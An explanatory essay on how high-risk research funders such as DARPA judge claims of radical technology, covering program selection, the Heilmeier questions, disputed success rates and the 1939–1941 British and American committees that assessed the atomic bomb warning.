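# How high-risk funding agencies have judged claims of transformative technology

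## What high-risk funders do and the two ways they can be wrong

Much public money for science passes through peer review, in which outside experts score researchers' proposals and officials fund the ones that score best. A few public agencies instead knowingly back research that is likely to fail, because success would be very valuable. They let one expert on a short appointment, the program manager, decide most of what gets funded. These high-risk funders have paid for stealth aircraft, the network that became the internet, and an attempt at spying by telepathy.

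The other agencies are modeled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US defense department. President Eisenhower founded it in early 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to protect the country from further technological surprises. It runs no laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), most of its spending goes to companies and universities under contract, overseen by about 100 program managers in a staff of more than 200. DARPA gives its 2026 budget as $4.322 billion.

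ARPA-E, the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy, applies the same design to energy technology with roughly a tenth of the money. Congress authorized it in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. It calls its program managers "program directors". Parliament created Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, through a 2022 act, with £800 million to start. The act expressly lets ARIA favor work with a high risk of failure.

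High-risk funders differ from ordinary grant agencies mostly in who can approve a project. At the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, program managers generally inherit existing programs, must use review panels, and choose projects mainly by the panels' rankings. A DARPA manager creates the program, can choose whether to consult outside reviewers, and can stop a project that isn't making progress, as long as the agency's leaders agree. In an account of its own culture, DARPA (2016) defends this arrangement as a way to avoid the "lowest-common-denominator" choices that committees sometimes make.

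Managers stay three to five years, and their badges show the date they must leave. The agency values newcomers who do not know what has failed before, because an idea that was hopeless ten years ago may now be feasible. The Congressional Research Service also reports complaints that high turnover erases institutional memory and leads to duplicated work, and that managers who recruit their successors keep drawing on the same circle of researchers.

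### One idea's path through DARPA

Cheney and Van Atta (2019), in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, traced how the stealth aircraft began. In 1974 Chuck Myers, a Pentagon official in charge of air warfare programs, described to Robert Moore of DARPA's tactical office a combat plane that radar would barely detect. Myers called it Harvey, after the invisible rabbit in the play and film. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's research chief, Malcolm Currie, sent a memo that complained of too little innovation and invited radical ideas. Moore proposed Harvey and assigned it to Ken Perko, a new program manager who had worked on drones that were hard to see on radar.

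More often the idea starts with the manager. Joshua Elliott, a program manager from 2017 to 2023, said in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that candidates pitch a program at their job interview, and that nine times out of ten they end up running a modified version or a different program. A small preliminary project, called a seedling, can first test the central concept and move it, in DARPA's phrase, from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". The manager then spends months refining the pitch, first with the office director and then before an agency-wide council. DARPA's director and deputy director make the final decision.

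George Heilmeier was the director in the stealth case. By the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs, and Heilmeier, Moore and Perko concluded that only a full-scale flight would convince anyone. Heilmeier also refused to go ahead without Air Force backing. The Air Force saw little use for a strike aircraft that gave up so much performance, and it had other priorities, above all the plane that became the F-16. Currie and the Air Force chief of staff agreed that the Air Force would support the prototype as long as no money came out of its existing programs.

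Funders then look for people to do the work. Perko contacted aircraft companies directly, which was normal at the time; the Good Science Project describes managers of the 1960s and 1970s telephoning the researchers they wanted. This method left out the company behind one of DARPA's most famous successes. DARPA did not invite Lockheed because nobody at the agency thought of it as active in tactical aircraft. Lockheed heard about the project, asked to join without pay, and went on to build both the prototype and the F-117A fighter that followed.

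Today DARPA publishes open calls for proposals. Larry Jackel, who ran robotics programs there, recalled in *Program Management at DARPA* (2019) that a call typically drew five to ten times as many proposals as DARPA could fund, and that one manager might have to read a hundred. A current call, the *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), therefore requires a short summary or abstract before any full proposal. It also excludes work that would bring mainly evolutionary improvements, so DARPA can reject a proposal for being too cautious.

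DARPA (2014) issued rules to its staff for selecting proposals. At least three government employees review each proposal against the published criteria, never against other proposals. The program manager reads their reports and recommends what to fund. The manager may override a review, but must explain why in writing and get the office director's approval. A manager on loan from a university may not judge that university's proposal, and anyone who owns more than $15,000 of stock in a bidder must withdraw from the whole competition.

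DARPA presents itself as willing to overrule experts. In one story it tells, an engineer claimed that a new armor would improve survival in roadside bombings by a factor of five. The experts DARPA consulted thought a factor of two was probably the limit and advised against funding the work. DARPA funded it anyway, and survivability rose tenfold. However, DARPA names neither the engineer nor the program, and it doesn't list the times it ignored its experts and they turned out to be right.

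Once work starts, the manager checks it against milestones. Elliott gathered everyone on a program, sometimes 200 people, every six months. Funding lasts only a few years, and a program typically ends when its manager leaves, according to DARPA's *Commitment to Small Businesses*. If the results are good, the manager tries to arrange a transition, in which a military service or a company adopts the technology. For stealth, Heilmeier forced the negotiation over adoption to happen before the prototype existed.

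### The Heilmeier questions

Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, left a list of questions for anyone proposing a program. Federal Times' *DARPA DSO director pitch us problems not solutions* (2017) reported that staff carry them on the back of their ID cards. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* gives eight questions, which are listed below, slightly shortened, with the weakness each can expose.

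1. What are you trying to do, without jargon? Technical language can conceal the lack of a definite aim, and the people who approve a program are often not experts in its field.
2. How is it done today, and what are the limits of current practice? Proposers who cannot answer may be repeating finished work, or solving a problem that nobody has.
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed? This catches a desirable result with no mechanism behind it.
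4. Who cares, and what difference would success make? Plenty of clever work has no user. Heilmeier's insistence on Air Force backing was this question put into practice.
5. What are the risks? Someone who sees none has probably not looked for the point at which the idea would break.
6. How much will it cost? Pamela Melroy, a deputy office director, told DARPA that a $10 million gamble is one thing, but "if you're spending $80 million, you'd like it to work."
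7. How long will it take? Some payoffs stay five years away forever.
8. What are the midterm and final "exams" to check for success? A proposer with no answer is making a claim that no result could count against.

The eighth question does the most to keep a funder honest, because the exams are fixed in advance and nobody can redefine success once the results are in. The midterm also saves money if it tests the weakest part of the idea early. DARPA's ALASA program set out to launch small satellites cheaply from an aircraft, using a propellant that combined fuel and oxidizer in one liquid. Tests showed that the liquid was dangerously volatile, and DARPA stopped developing the rocket at the end of 2015. A numerical target helps too. The stealth managers wanted to cut radar visibility by an order of magnitude, so the slight improvements most companies offered were plainly inadequate.

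The quality of an exam depends on who sets it, though, and at DARPA that is the manager whose idea is being tested. Jackel helped plan the field trials of the robots in programs he had proposed. Elliott partly separated the roles in a program on machine social intelligence, where one team designed the experiments and ran the evaluations while others built the software.

### False positives and false negatives

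A funder commits a false positive when it backs a claim, or acts on a warning, that turns out to be wrong. It commits a false negative when it rejects or neglects a claim or warning that turns out to be right.

False positives leave evidence, such as contracts and crashed vehicles, and can bring political trouble. During the Vietnam War, DARPA supported a "mechanical elephant" for jungle transport. A later director, Eberhardt Rechtin, called it a "damn fool" project and ended it before it could attract Congress's attention. Observers do not always agree on what counts as a failure. DARPA's HTV-2 glider made two test flights, in 2010 and 2011, and each ended about nine minutes into a planned thirty. The Congressional Research Service lists the glider among the agency's disappointments, while DARPA named the man who ran the project Program Manager of the Year. Measured success rates depend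 heavily on which view one adopts.

False negatives leave little evidence. Under the rules of DARPA (2014), staff may not tell a rejected applicant how many others applied or how many won. The agency must keep a rejected proposal for six years and three months. But a program runs for several years, and one manager estimated to DARPA that moving the technology into use can take five or ten more. By the time a rejected idea is shown to work elsewhere, the agency will often no longer be required to keep the file. The idea can be shown to work only if someone else funds it, so if every funder refuses, outsiders can't tell whether it was a good idea or a bad one.

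Historians cannot easily correct for this. Cheney and Van Atta caution that DARPA, like most organizations, publicizes its successes more than its failures, and that the programs outsiders can study may differ from the rest. The Heilmeier questions have a similar bias, since they mostly screen out ideas that would waste money. John Garofolo, a former program manager at IARPA, the intelligence agencies' version of DARPA, later added a question about what would follow if nobody pursued the idea. It is the only one of the questions that draws attention to what might be lost by refusing an idea. He described the change in a January 2026 comment on The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0*.

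### Twenty long shots

A handful of results reveals little about a funder's judgment. Suppose an agency backs twenty projects at 5 units each, and each has an independent 5% chance of returning 300. The portfolio costs 100 and has an expected return of 20 × 0.05 × 300 = 300, which makes it an excellent investment. But the chance that all twenty projects fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and the agency would then have nothing to show for its money even though it chose well.

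A success also proves little. A worse agency, whose projects each have only a 1% chance of succeeding, can expect a return of 60 on its 100, a clear loss, but it still has an 18% chance of at least one success. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a given agency is equally likely to be the good one or the worse one. The auditor should put the chance that it is the good one at about 30% after twenty failures, and at about 70% after exactly one success in twenty. The good agency would have to back 59 projects with the same odds as its current ones to push its risk of total failure below 5%.

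With the same numbers, turning down one of these projects saves 5 but gives up 15 on average, a net loss of 10. Refusing is still comfortable for officials, because the project would have failed nineteen times out of twenty and the refusal would have looked wise.

The 36% figure holds only if the projects succeed or fail independently, and twenty projects that rest on the same mistaken physics would all fail together. DARPA's habit of paying several teams to try different approaches, which *The DARPA Model* calls a "portfolio policy", offers some protection against this. Projects can also improve as they go, so a program that looks like a blunder early on may still succeed. Zoldi, in *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough*, describes the early American spy satellites, flown under the name Discoverer. The first thirteen flights failed or carried no payload, and the fourteenth succeeded in August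 1960.

### Warnings

Some people who make claims about radical technology want others to take precautions and aren't asking for a research grant. They believe that a dangerous weapon or organism will soon be possible.

A funder that backs a worthless idea loses the fixed sum the applicant asked for. Acting on a warning may mean halting research, keeping results secret or restricting a product, and people who never agreed to these measures bear much of the expense. But ignoring a sound warning can do far more harm than missing an invention.

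Warnings are also harder to grade afterwards than research programs, which at least leave something like a working aircraft when they succeed. Suppose the example instead has twenty warnings, each with a 5% chance of being right. Ignoring a true warning would lead to a loss of 300, which a precaution costing 5 would prevent. The sums come out as before, and acting on all twenty is clearly worthwhile. But if the precautions work, the record will show twenty expenses and no disasters, whether or not any of the warnings was true.

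Warnings lack the process that proposals have, with a call, published criteria and an official who must answer. DARPA's mission includes preventing technological surprise, so it may take up a warning about a foreign weapon if a manager can turn it into a program, but a warning that calls for restraint gives the manager nothing to build. The closest thing to a procedure is a question that Jason Matheny added to Heilmeier's list as director of IARPA, about how others might misperceive or misuse a program and how to prevent it. ARPA-H, the health agency built on the same model, has adopted it too, as The Learning Agency notes. The question applies to work that the agency is about to fund. Often no official is responsible for receiving warnings about anyone else's work, so the person who brings one must first find someone in government willing to take it up.

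## How often high-risk programs succeed

People who follow DARPA give figures for how often its programs succeed that range from about one in twenty to two in three. They disagree mostly about what counts as success. A hit rate is the share of funded programs that succeed under a stated definition. DARPA's evaluators have mostly used transition as their definition, since it can at least be traced to a contract or a weapon.

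### The programs DARPA began in 1991

The best count is in the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001). The study isn't fully independent, because DARPA paid for it and a DARPA program manager contributed ideas and information. But its method was sound, because the institute traced the outcome of every program it could identify that began in fiscal 1991, and a success rate can't be calculated from successes alone. Earlier data suggested that DARPA technologies take five to twenty years to reach the field, so ten years was about the right time to wait before counting.

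The researchers had to piece together the list of programs from directors' statements, old calls for proposals and a printout of budget data. They found 18 and acknowledged that they might have missed some. They deliberately left out one counter-drug program, which DARPA soon handed to the Justice Department. Then they interviewed the program managers and, where they could, the contractors and military officers involved.

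Twelve of the 18 programs (67%) had transitioned a product. The researchers had expected about 25%. They counted a program if its product had become all or part of a military system in use or of a major system still under development, and if DARPA had played a substantial part. Of the other six programs, five had failed and one was still in research.

If we treat these 18 programs as a random sample of DARPA's work, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 44% to 84%. The real uncertainty is greater, because programs that start in the same year share a director, a budget and a political climate. In fiscal 1991, the Cold War was ending, and Congress gave DARPA $50 million specifically for cooperative projects with industry.

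### Why the rate was so high

The institute used an industry benchmark to judge whether 67% was good. Stevens and Burley had estimated in 1997 that about one in 3,000 raw ideas succeeds commercially, as do 11% of "significant developments", 25% of "major developments" and 59% of products that reach launch. The institute placed DARPA's programs between the significant and major stages, so it expected 18 to 25% of them to succeed.

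That placement matters a lot, because 67% would look fairly ordinary next to the launch figure. The definitions of success also differ. Companies judge a product by whether it makes money, while a DARPA product counted as a success once a major development program took it up, even if no soldier had used it yet. The institute claimed only that DARPA was doing "at least a credible job" by comparison.

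The result surprised the researchers, and one explanation they considered was that 1991 had an unusual mix of programs. Five were "insertion" programs, set up to get a technology into military systems quickly, and four were consortia, in which companies shared the costs and the results. Seven of these nine transitioned, compared with five of the other nine (56%). The difference is only two programs and could easily be chance. The 95% interval for five successes in nine runs from about 27% to 81%.

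The researchers also suspected that DARPA had taken less risk than usual that year. Companies with their own money in a project tend to be cautious. The researchers graded each product's impact as "significant", "very significant" or "disruptive". The lowest grade, "significant", meant only that the product had transitioned. Eight of the twelve successes got that grade, and none was graded "disruptive". The researchers called six of about 125 products from DARPA's first forty years disruptive, including stealth and the internet. They admitted that the grades were subjective, and ten years may be too short to tell whether a technology is disruptive. But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had complained in 1999 that DARPA did not have enough high-risk, high-payoff programs.

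The last explanation was that the researchers had looked harder. Before studying the 1991 programs, they had compiled a list of DARPA's transitions in the 1990s from more than 25 documents, interviews, and a search of the agency's records. That list contained only half of the 1991 successes. If 1991 was typical, DARPA has overlooked about half of its own transitions. A hit rate estimated from documents alone will be much too low.

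The institute blamed the gaps on turnover among program managers, poor record keeping, and companies that do not mention DARPA's funding when they sell the results. It also remarked in a footnote that there "may be method in this madness", meaning that DARPA may have avoided publishing a success rate because Congress had misread such numbers in the past.

Of the six programs that did not transition, three had no clear objective and no plan for transition, and the military services showed little interest in them. Another program made diamond for carrying heat away from electronics and cut its price from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. The program succeeded technically but was counted as a failure, because the services would have had to re-engineer their existing equipment to use the material and overheating was not a critical problem for them.

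In the 1970s, DARPA paid for a rocket belt that would let soldiers fly. The Army never fielded it, but the belt's unusually efficient engine went into the Tomahawk cruise missile. An evaluator could therefore count the program as a failure or a success, depending on whether they tracked the belt or the engine.

### An audit that could not produce a rate

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), tried to measure DARPA's transitions again in *Key Factors Drive Transition of Technologies* (2015). It looked at the 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014. It concluded that DARPA had had some success, but it could not reliably report how much because DARPA defined and assessed its transitions inconsistently. Any rate would also have overstated DARPA's success, because it would have left out the programs that DARPA stopped early.

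Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), a news report on the audit, describes one disputed case. DARPA had paid for research on biofouling, the growth of algae and barnacles on ships' hulls. The agency recorded the project as a transition because the work went on to further development, but GAO recorded it as a failure to transition because the program's funding then ended. They agreed about what had happened, but the defense department had no standard definition of a transition, so its agencies could choose their own.

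GAO studied only ten programs closely, so reclassifying one of them changes the success rate by ten percentage points. Among 150 programs, the same change would move the rate by less than one point.

GAO chose the ten at random and looked for what had helped programs transition. It found four factors:

- military or commercial demand for the technology
- a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest
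- collaboration with the organizations that might take the technology over
- achievement of clearly defined technical goals

GAO thought the first two mattered most, and they were generally visible when a program began. Ten cases cannot establish causes, but the finding about demand fits the 1991 programs, where lack of interest from the services was associated with failure. A high-risk funder could raise its success rate by backing only technologies that a customer already wants, but in 1975 that policy would have ruled out stealth, for which the Air Force saw little use.

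GAO found that DARPA put radical innovation ahead of transition and left transition to its program managers, who got little training in it. GAO recommended regular reviews of transition plans, more training and wider release of technical data. The Defense Department declined, saying that DARPA's milestone reviews already covered transition and that an office within the agency had been helping managers with it since 2013 and recording how each program ended. In June 2018 DARPA said it planned no further action, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

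### The saying that most DARPA projects fail

People often say that 80 or 90% of DARPA's projects fail. The figure goes back at least to "Army of Extreme Thinkers", an article by Charles Piller in the Los Angeles Times on August 14, 2003. According to *DARPA's Bizarre Failures*, a blog post written the same day, the article said that 85 to 90% of projects fail to accomplish their stated goals. Mother Jones, drawing on the same article, attributed the figure to DARPA's chief and described the projects as failing to meet their "full objectives". The director at the time was Anthony Tether, who held the post from 2001 to 2009, according to DARPA. Neither account mentions a count of projects behind the number, so it is probably best read as an experienced director's estimate.

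Even if accurate, the estimate is consistent with the Potomac study, because DARPA sets very ambitious goals and a program can miss them and still produce something useful. If 85 to 90% of the 18 programs from 1991 fell short of their full objectives, only two or three met them, and at least nine of the twelve transitions came from programs that failed by the director's standard.

Benjamin Reinhardt, in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why and how does DARPA work?* (2020), wrote that only 5 to 10 of every 100 programs produce transformative research, while DARPA ends 10% of its projects early. By those figures, about 80% of programs run to the end without producing transformative research. Whether DARPA seems successful depends mainly on how one classifies these programs.

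Many insiders would rather drop the word "failure". Stephen Winchell, who became DARPA's director in 2025, told Aerospace America that it was "really not the right word". He said he encouraged developers to kill their own programs once a concept clearly could go no further. Adam Russell, a former deputy director of ARPA-H, told The Learning Agency that "the only real failure is failure we learned nothing from". Avoiding the label makes some sense, since people who fear it will keep hopeless projects alive. But Russell's definition is far too generous, because nearly every program teaches somebody something and so almost none would count as a failure.

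### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Other defense programs have published success rates, and most of them pick much safer projects than DARPA does. GAO's *Defense Technology Development* (2013) covered 20 programs that exist to move fairly mature technology into military use. The programs reported that, on average, over 70% of their projects had transitioned. The Rapid Innovation Program pays businesses for things like a hand pump that purifies water on the battlefield. GAO audited 44 of its projects from fiscal 2011 and found that 22 had transitioned, according to Nextgov's *Many Projects in Pentagon's Emerging Tech Program Still Stuck in Development* (2015). The table also includes the Technology Reinvestment Project, a DARPA effort of the 1990s. Its rate is a projection cited by the Potomac researchers.

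| Programs | Hit rate | What counted as success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 defense transition programs | over 70% | The project passed to a user or to another organization for more development | GAO |
| DARPA programs begun in fiscal 1991 | 67% | The product entered a military system in use or a major one under development | Potomac Institute for Policy Studies |
| Rapid Innovation Program, fiscal 2011 | 50% | The product reached a purchasing program, a military user, a prime contractor or the market | Nextgov |
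| Technology Reinvestment Project | 33% (projected) | The project led to a transition | Potomac Institute for Policy Studies |
| DARPA projects, 2003 estimate | 10–15% | The project met its full objectives | Mother Jones |
| DARPA programs, Reinhardt's estimate | 5–10% | The program produced transformative research | Marginal Revolution |

DARPA's 1991 programs succeeded almost as often as programs that deliberately choose mature technology. DARPA may be extraordinarily good at its job, but its 1991 programs could just as easily have been fairly safe, or the definition of success lenient. The success rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so it isn't a sound basis for ranking programs.

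Success rates depend heavily on what counts as a transition. About a quarter of the transitions in the 20 programs GAO reviewed were handovers to places such as test centers for further development, which is roughly what happened to the biofouling work. Excluding those handovers lowers a rate of 70% to about 53%. Most of the programs also stopped tracking projects after transition, so they could not tell whether anyone benefited. GAO asked the defense department to require such tracking, but the department replied that following hundreds of projects would take too much labor.

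It is also hard to decide how much credit an agency deserves for a product. The Potomac researchers give the M-16 rifle as an example of a DARPA transition. The manufacturer Fairchild proposed the design, while DARPA argued for a smaller, faster bullet and paid for trials in Vietnam, probably spending less than $1 million in all. The Army rejected the rifle and accepted it only after Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, stopped production of the heavier rifle it preferred. The government later spent $2 billion to $3 billion on M-16s. The researchers understandably did not try to divide the credit for any product among its contributors, so several agencies can each claim the same success, which raises all their hit rates.

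DARPA's contribution also depends on what would have happened without it. One of the 1991 consortia helped develop a type of tiny laser that became standard in fast internet equipment, with a market of $10 billion a year by 2001. The program's manager said the technology had been on the verge of a breakthrough and DARPA pushed it through. The manager may be biased about the program's importance, and if the technology really was that close, industry might have developed it without DARPA a few years later.

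A hit rate also gives a small success the same weight as an enormous one. The imaginary agency with twenty long shots was an excellent investment at a hit rate of 5%, but an agency that succeeded 67% of the time would lose money if each success returned only 1.2 times the cost of a project, because it would recover about 80% of what it spent (0.67 × 1.2). DARPA spent roughly $60 billion in its first forty years, in 2001 dollars, and much of the case that the money was well spent rests on a handful of products such as the internet. Piller's article quoted the forecaster Paul Saffo saying that DARPA had repaid its investment "by orders of magnitude". *DARPA's Bizarre Failures* replied, "I would love to see a study that showed this." The Potomac researchers considered attempting such a study but decided it was far beyond their resources.

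None of these rates accounts for the proposals that the funder turned down. Nextgov reported that the Rapid Innovation Program had received 11,000 short proposals and would fund about 435 projects. If half of those transition, the program will have about 218 successes. If 2% of the roughly 10,600 declined proposals would also have worked, the program will have missed about 211 successes, nearly as many as it achieved, and its success rate will still be 50%.

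## The atomic bomb warning, 1939 to 1941

In 1939 and 1940 a few refugee physicists warned the American and British governments that uranium could perhaps be used to make an enormously powerful bomb. Both governments appointed a committee to investigate. By July 1941 the British committee had worked out roughly how to build the bomb and what it would cost, while the American committee was still spending most of its small budget on studying whether uranium could produce power.

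The warning came out of the discovery of nuclear fission, which physicists announced in January 1939. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus gives off energy and two or three more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. In early 1939 nobody knew whether that could happen in a lump of uranium.

### Washington pays for graphite

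George Pegram, a dean at Columbia University, approached the Navy in March 1939 and sent Enrico Fermi, the Nobel laureate who had just joined Columbia, to meet its officers. Pegram doubted the project would succeed, according to the Naval Submarine League, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that in 1939 Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". The officers said they were interested and asked the physicists to keep in touch, but nothing else came of the meeting, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official history by Henry Smyth, a physicist who worked on the project.

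Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who was also working at Columbia, drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He later recalled that Fermi had called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard thought both he and Fermi were trying to be conservative, Fermi by playing down the possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

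Szilard then bypassed the Navy and appealed to President Roosevelt. He drafted a letter, dated August 2, 1939, warning that Germany might try to build extremely powerful bombs, and Albert Einstein signed it. Alexander Sachs, an economist with contacts in the White House, took it to Roosevelt in the fall. In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), the president said he had convened a board to investigate. Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards, chaired the board, and the other two members were ordnance officers from the Army and the Navy.

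The Briggs committee first met on October 21, 1939, with several physicists as guests. Five days later Szilard (1939), in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, proposed that the government test a pile of about 100 metric tons of graphite with 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide embedded in it. The graphite, a form of carbon, would slow the neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. The plan depended on how many neutrons the carbon would absorb, which a much smaller experiment could measure. If carbon absorbed many, the large pile was bound to fail and need not be built. If it absorbed very few, everyone would want to go ahead. If the result fell in between, the government would have to build the pile and risk failure. Szilard thought even a failure would be worthwhile, because without the test, uranium experiments abroad would remain a potential threat.

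This was an excellent exam in Heilmeier's sense, since Szilard decided in advance what should follow from each result. But it tested only whether a reactor would work. A pile of that size might generate power or drive a ship, but it was far too big for a bomb. The committee's report of November 1 mentioned a bomb as a possibility, but experiments with the graphite and uranium oxide it recommended buying could not show whether one would work.

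The money also came slowly. Briggs reported the first transfer, $6,000 from the Army and Navy, on February 20, 1940. In April the committee made no recommendation because it was waiting for the carbon measurements, which turned out to be encouraging. In June a group of physicists advised spending about $140,000. Szilard recalled Briggs telling the group that it would be dissolved after that one meeting, because if the government spent a large sum and the chain reaction failed, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad to have taken the advice of recent immigrants. Roosevelt put the committee under the new National Defense Research Committee, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush. Columbia got a $40,000 contract in November. A year later the government had approved sixteen uranium projects totaling about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology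 had a budget of several million dollars.

I think the first grant was sensible, because a few thousand dollars paid for a measurement that would decide the next step, and the experts behind the claim doubted it themselves. The four-month wait for the money is much harder to defend, because the warning was about a race with Germany and the sum was trivial.

### Six hundred grams

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were refugees at the University of Birmingham. Britain classed them as enemy aliens but let them work on nuclear physics because officials considered it less sensitive than radar. The historian Cameron Reed (2025) writes in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* that Frisch asked Peierls around February 1940 what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235. This isotope makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs many of the neutrons a chain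 reaction needs.

Most physicists had been thinking about natural uranium, which looked hopeless for a bomb. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* explains that a reaction in natural uranium would rely on slowed neutrons and take at least a ten-thousandth of a second to multiply appreciably. By then the uranium would have blown itself apart with about the force of an ordinary explosive. In pure uranium-235, fast neutrons would sustain the reaction, which would grow by a factor of about 2.7 every four billionths of a second. Much of the energy would be released before the metal had time to expand.

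They then calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. A small sphere loses too many neutrons through its surface, so there is a critical mass below which no chain reaction can sustain itself. The calculation had three steps:

1. They assumed that each nucleus presents fast neutrons with a target area for fission, called the cross-section, of 10 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters).
2. At the density they assumed for the metal, a neutron would travel 2.6 centimeters on average before it split a nucleus.
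3. The critical radius came to 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimeters, which gives a mass of about 600 grams.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls suggested about one kilogram of uranium-235 for a bomb, and calculated that five kilograms would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. In a plainer summary for officials, they gave a figure of 1,000 tons and said the blast would probably cover the center of a big city.

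The critical mass is about 46 kilograms, so their estimate was too low by a factor of 77. The Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, traces the error to the cross-section, which is about 1.2 barns. Frisch and Peierls seem to have relied on a Paris measurement that covered every kind of collision, including those that cause no fission. In their formula the critical mass varies with the inverse cube of the cross-section, so correcting the cross-section alone would have raised their estimate to about 350 kilograms. Other simplifications made the estimate too high. For example, they ignored the scattering of neutrons inside the uranium, which gives the neutrons more chances to cause fission before they escape.

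The Frisch-Peierls memorandum was badly wrong about the critical mass, but the mistake was easy to find because the memorandum included the calculation. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, remembered American measurements by Merle Tuve that implied a cross-section of only about 0.4 barns. He suspected that Tuve's value was somewhat too low and started a program at Liverpool, with Frisch, to measure the cross-section properly. Despite its error, the memorandum was a more useful warning than Einstein's letter because a critic could see which number to measure next. The letter gave a skeptical official nothing comparable to check.

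### The MAUD report

The head of the physics department at Birmingham passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's scientific committee on air warfare. Tizard asked the physicist G. P. Thomson to convene a group to investigate. The group became known as the MAUD Committee after someone misread a telegram that mentioned Niels Bohr's housekeeper, Maud Ray.

The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief". It concluded in July 1941 that about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would make a bomb equal to 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant producing a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost about £5 million. The chemical company ICI estimated that material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee recommended giving the work the highest priority.

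The committee also admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale. Less than a critical mass would not explode, so the first real test would come after most of the money had been spent. The committee proposed testing the parts instead. It had already run laboratory experiments on separating the isotopes, and it wanted to try a 20-stage model of the separation plant before any very large spending. It thought its estimate of the critical mass was uncertain but very unlikely to be wrong enough to change the conclusion.

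### How Washington changed its mind

In the spring of 1941 Briggs asked for an impartial review of the American work. The National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton, which produced three reports in six months. The committee was first asked to judge whether more money and pressure were justified. Its first report, *Report of the Uranium Committee*, urged a much stronger effort, mostly on achieving a chain reaction in natural uranium. Compton listed three military uses: scattering radioactive material over enemy territory, powering ships, and bombs, which he did not expect before 1945.

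The second report, in July, disappointed Bush. A few days later, as Atomic Archive recounts, he received a draft of the MAUD report. That fall he described the British findings to Roosevelt, who agreed to expand the program and share information fully with Britain before the Academy committee had finished its third report. Bush and his close colleague James Conant had asked the committee to look again, partly because of the British optimism.

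The third National Academy of Sciences report (1941) dealt specifically with a uranium-235 bomb. On November 6 the committee called the bomb's feasibility "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". It estimated that the bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. The range was wide mainly because the fast-neutron cross-section was still uncertain. About a hundredth of a gram of separated uranium-235 might have been enough to narrow it, but nobody had that much yet. The committee expected the separation plant to cost $50 million to $100 million, and the rest of the work about $30 million.

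The table compares the estimates with the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, as described by Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*.

| | Uranium in the bomb | Explosive energy | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 5 kg (larger version) | several thousand tons of dynamite | no date given |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | 11 kg | 1,800 tons of TNT | end of 1943 |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg | about 300 tons of TNT per kg | in three or four years |
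| Hiroshima bomb | 64 kg | about 15,000 tons of TNT | August 1945 |

The Academy committee made the most accurate predictions. Its timetable was right, and its estimate of the explosive yield was close to that of the Hiroshima bomb, which released the equivalent of about 230 tons of TNT per kilogram of uranium. Everyone badly underestimated the cost. The whole American project came to about $2 billion.

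Smyth describes the British and American reviews as independent because the Academy committee never saw the MAUD report. I think this overstates their independence. The committee's third report cites a secret British manuscript on how efficiently a bomb would explode, so both conclusions rested partly on the same calculations. Smyth also says that tangible progress in the preceding eighteen months "was not great" and that the change in psychology perhaps mattered more. By late 1941 war looked close, and spending that would have seemed enormous in 1940 now seemed an ordinary precaution. The MAUD report probably brought the decision forward, but officials were already much readier to spend when they received it.

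### Why the British committee was faster

Membership does not fully explain the difference between the American and British committees. The original Briggs committee had no nuclear physicist among its three members, while MAUD had several of the best in Britain. But the Americans largely fixed this in June 1940, when the reorganized committee took in Pegram, the chemist Harold Urey and several physicists, including Tuve, whose measurements had exposed the error in the memorandum. The American committee therefore had the relevant expert for more than a year and still concentrated on the graphite pile. Both countries consulted the refugees who had raised the alarm but kept them off their committees.

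The question each committee set out to answer seems to have mattered more. MAUD started from a specific claim about a bomb, and it noticed that the Americans were mostly working on energy. Compton's committee also gave a much more definite answer about a bomb once it was asked about one. By then it had better data, including new cross-section measurements, so the change in the question can't fully explain the change in the answer.

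The committees also differed in how easily they could get experiments done. James Chadwick could start measurements in his own laboratory, and MAUD had engineers in industry estimate costs and dates. Briggs's committee made recommendations, but other bodies had to find the money and sign the contracts. Its June 1940 proposal took almost five months to become a contract.

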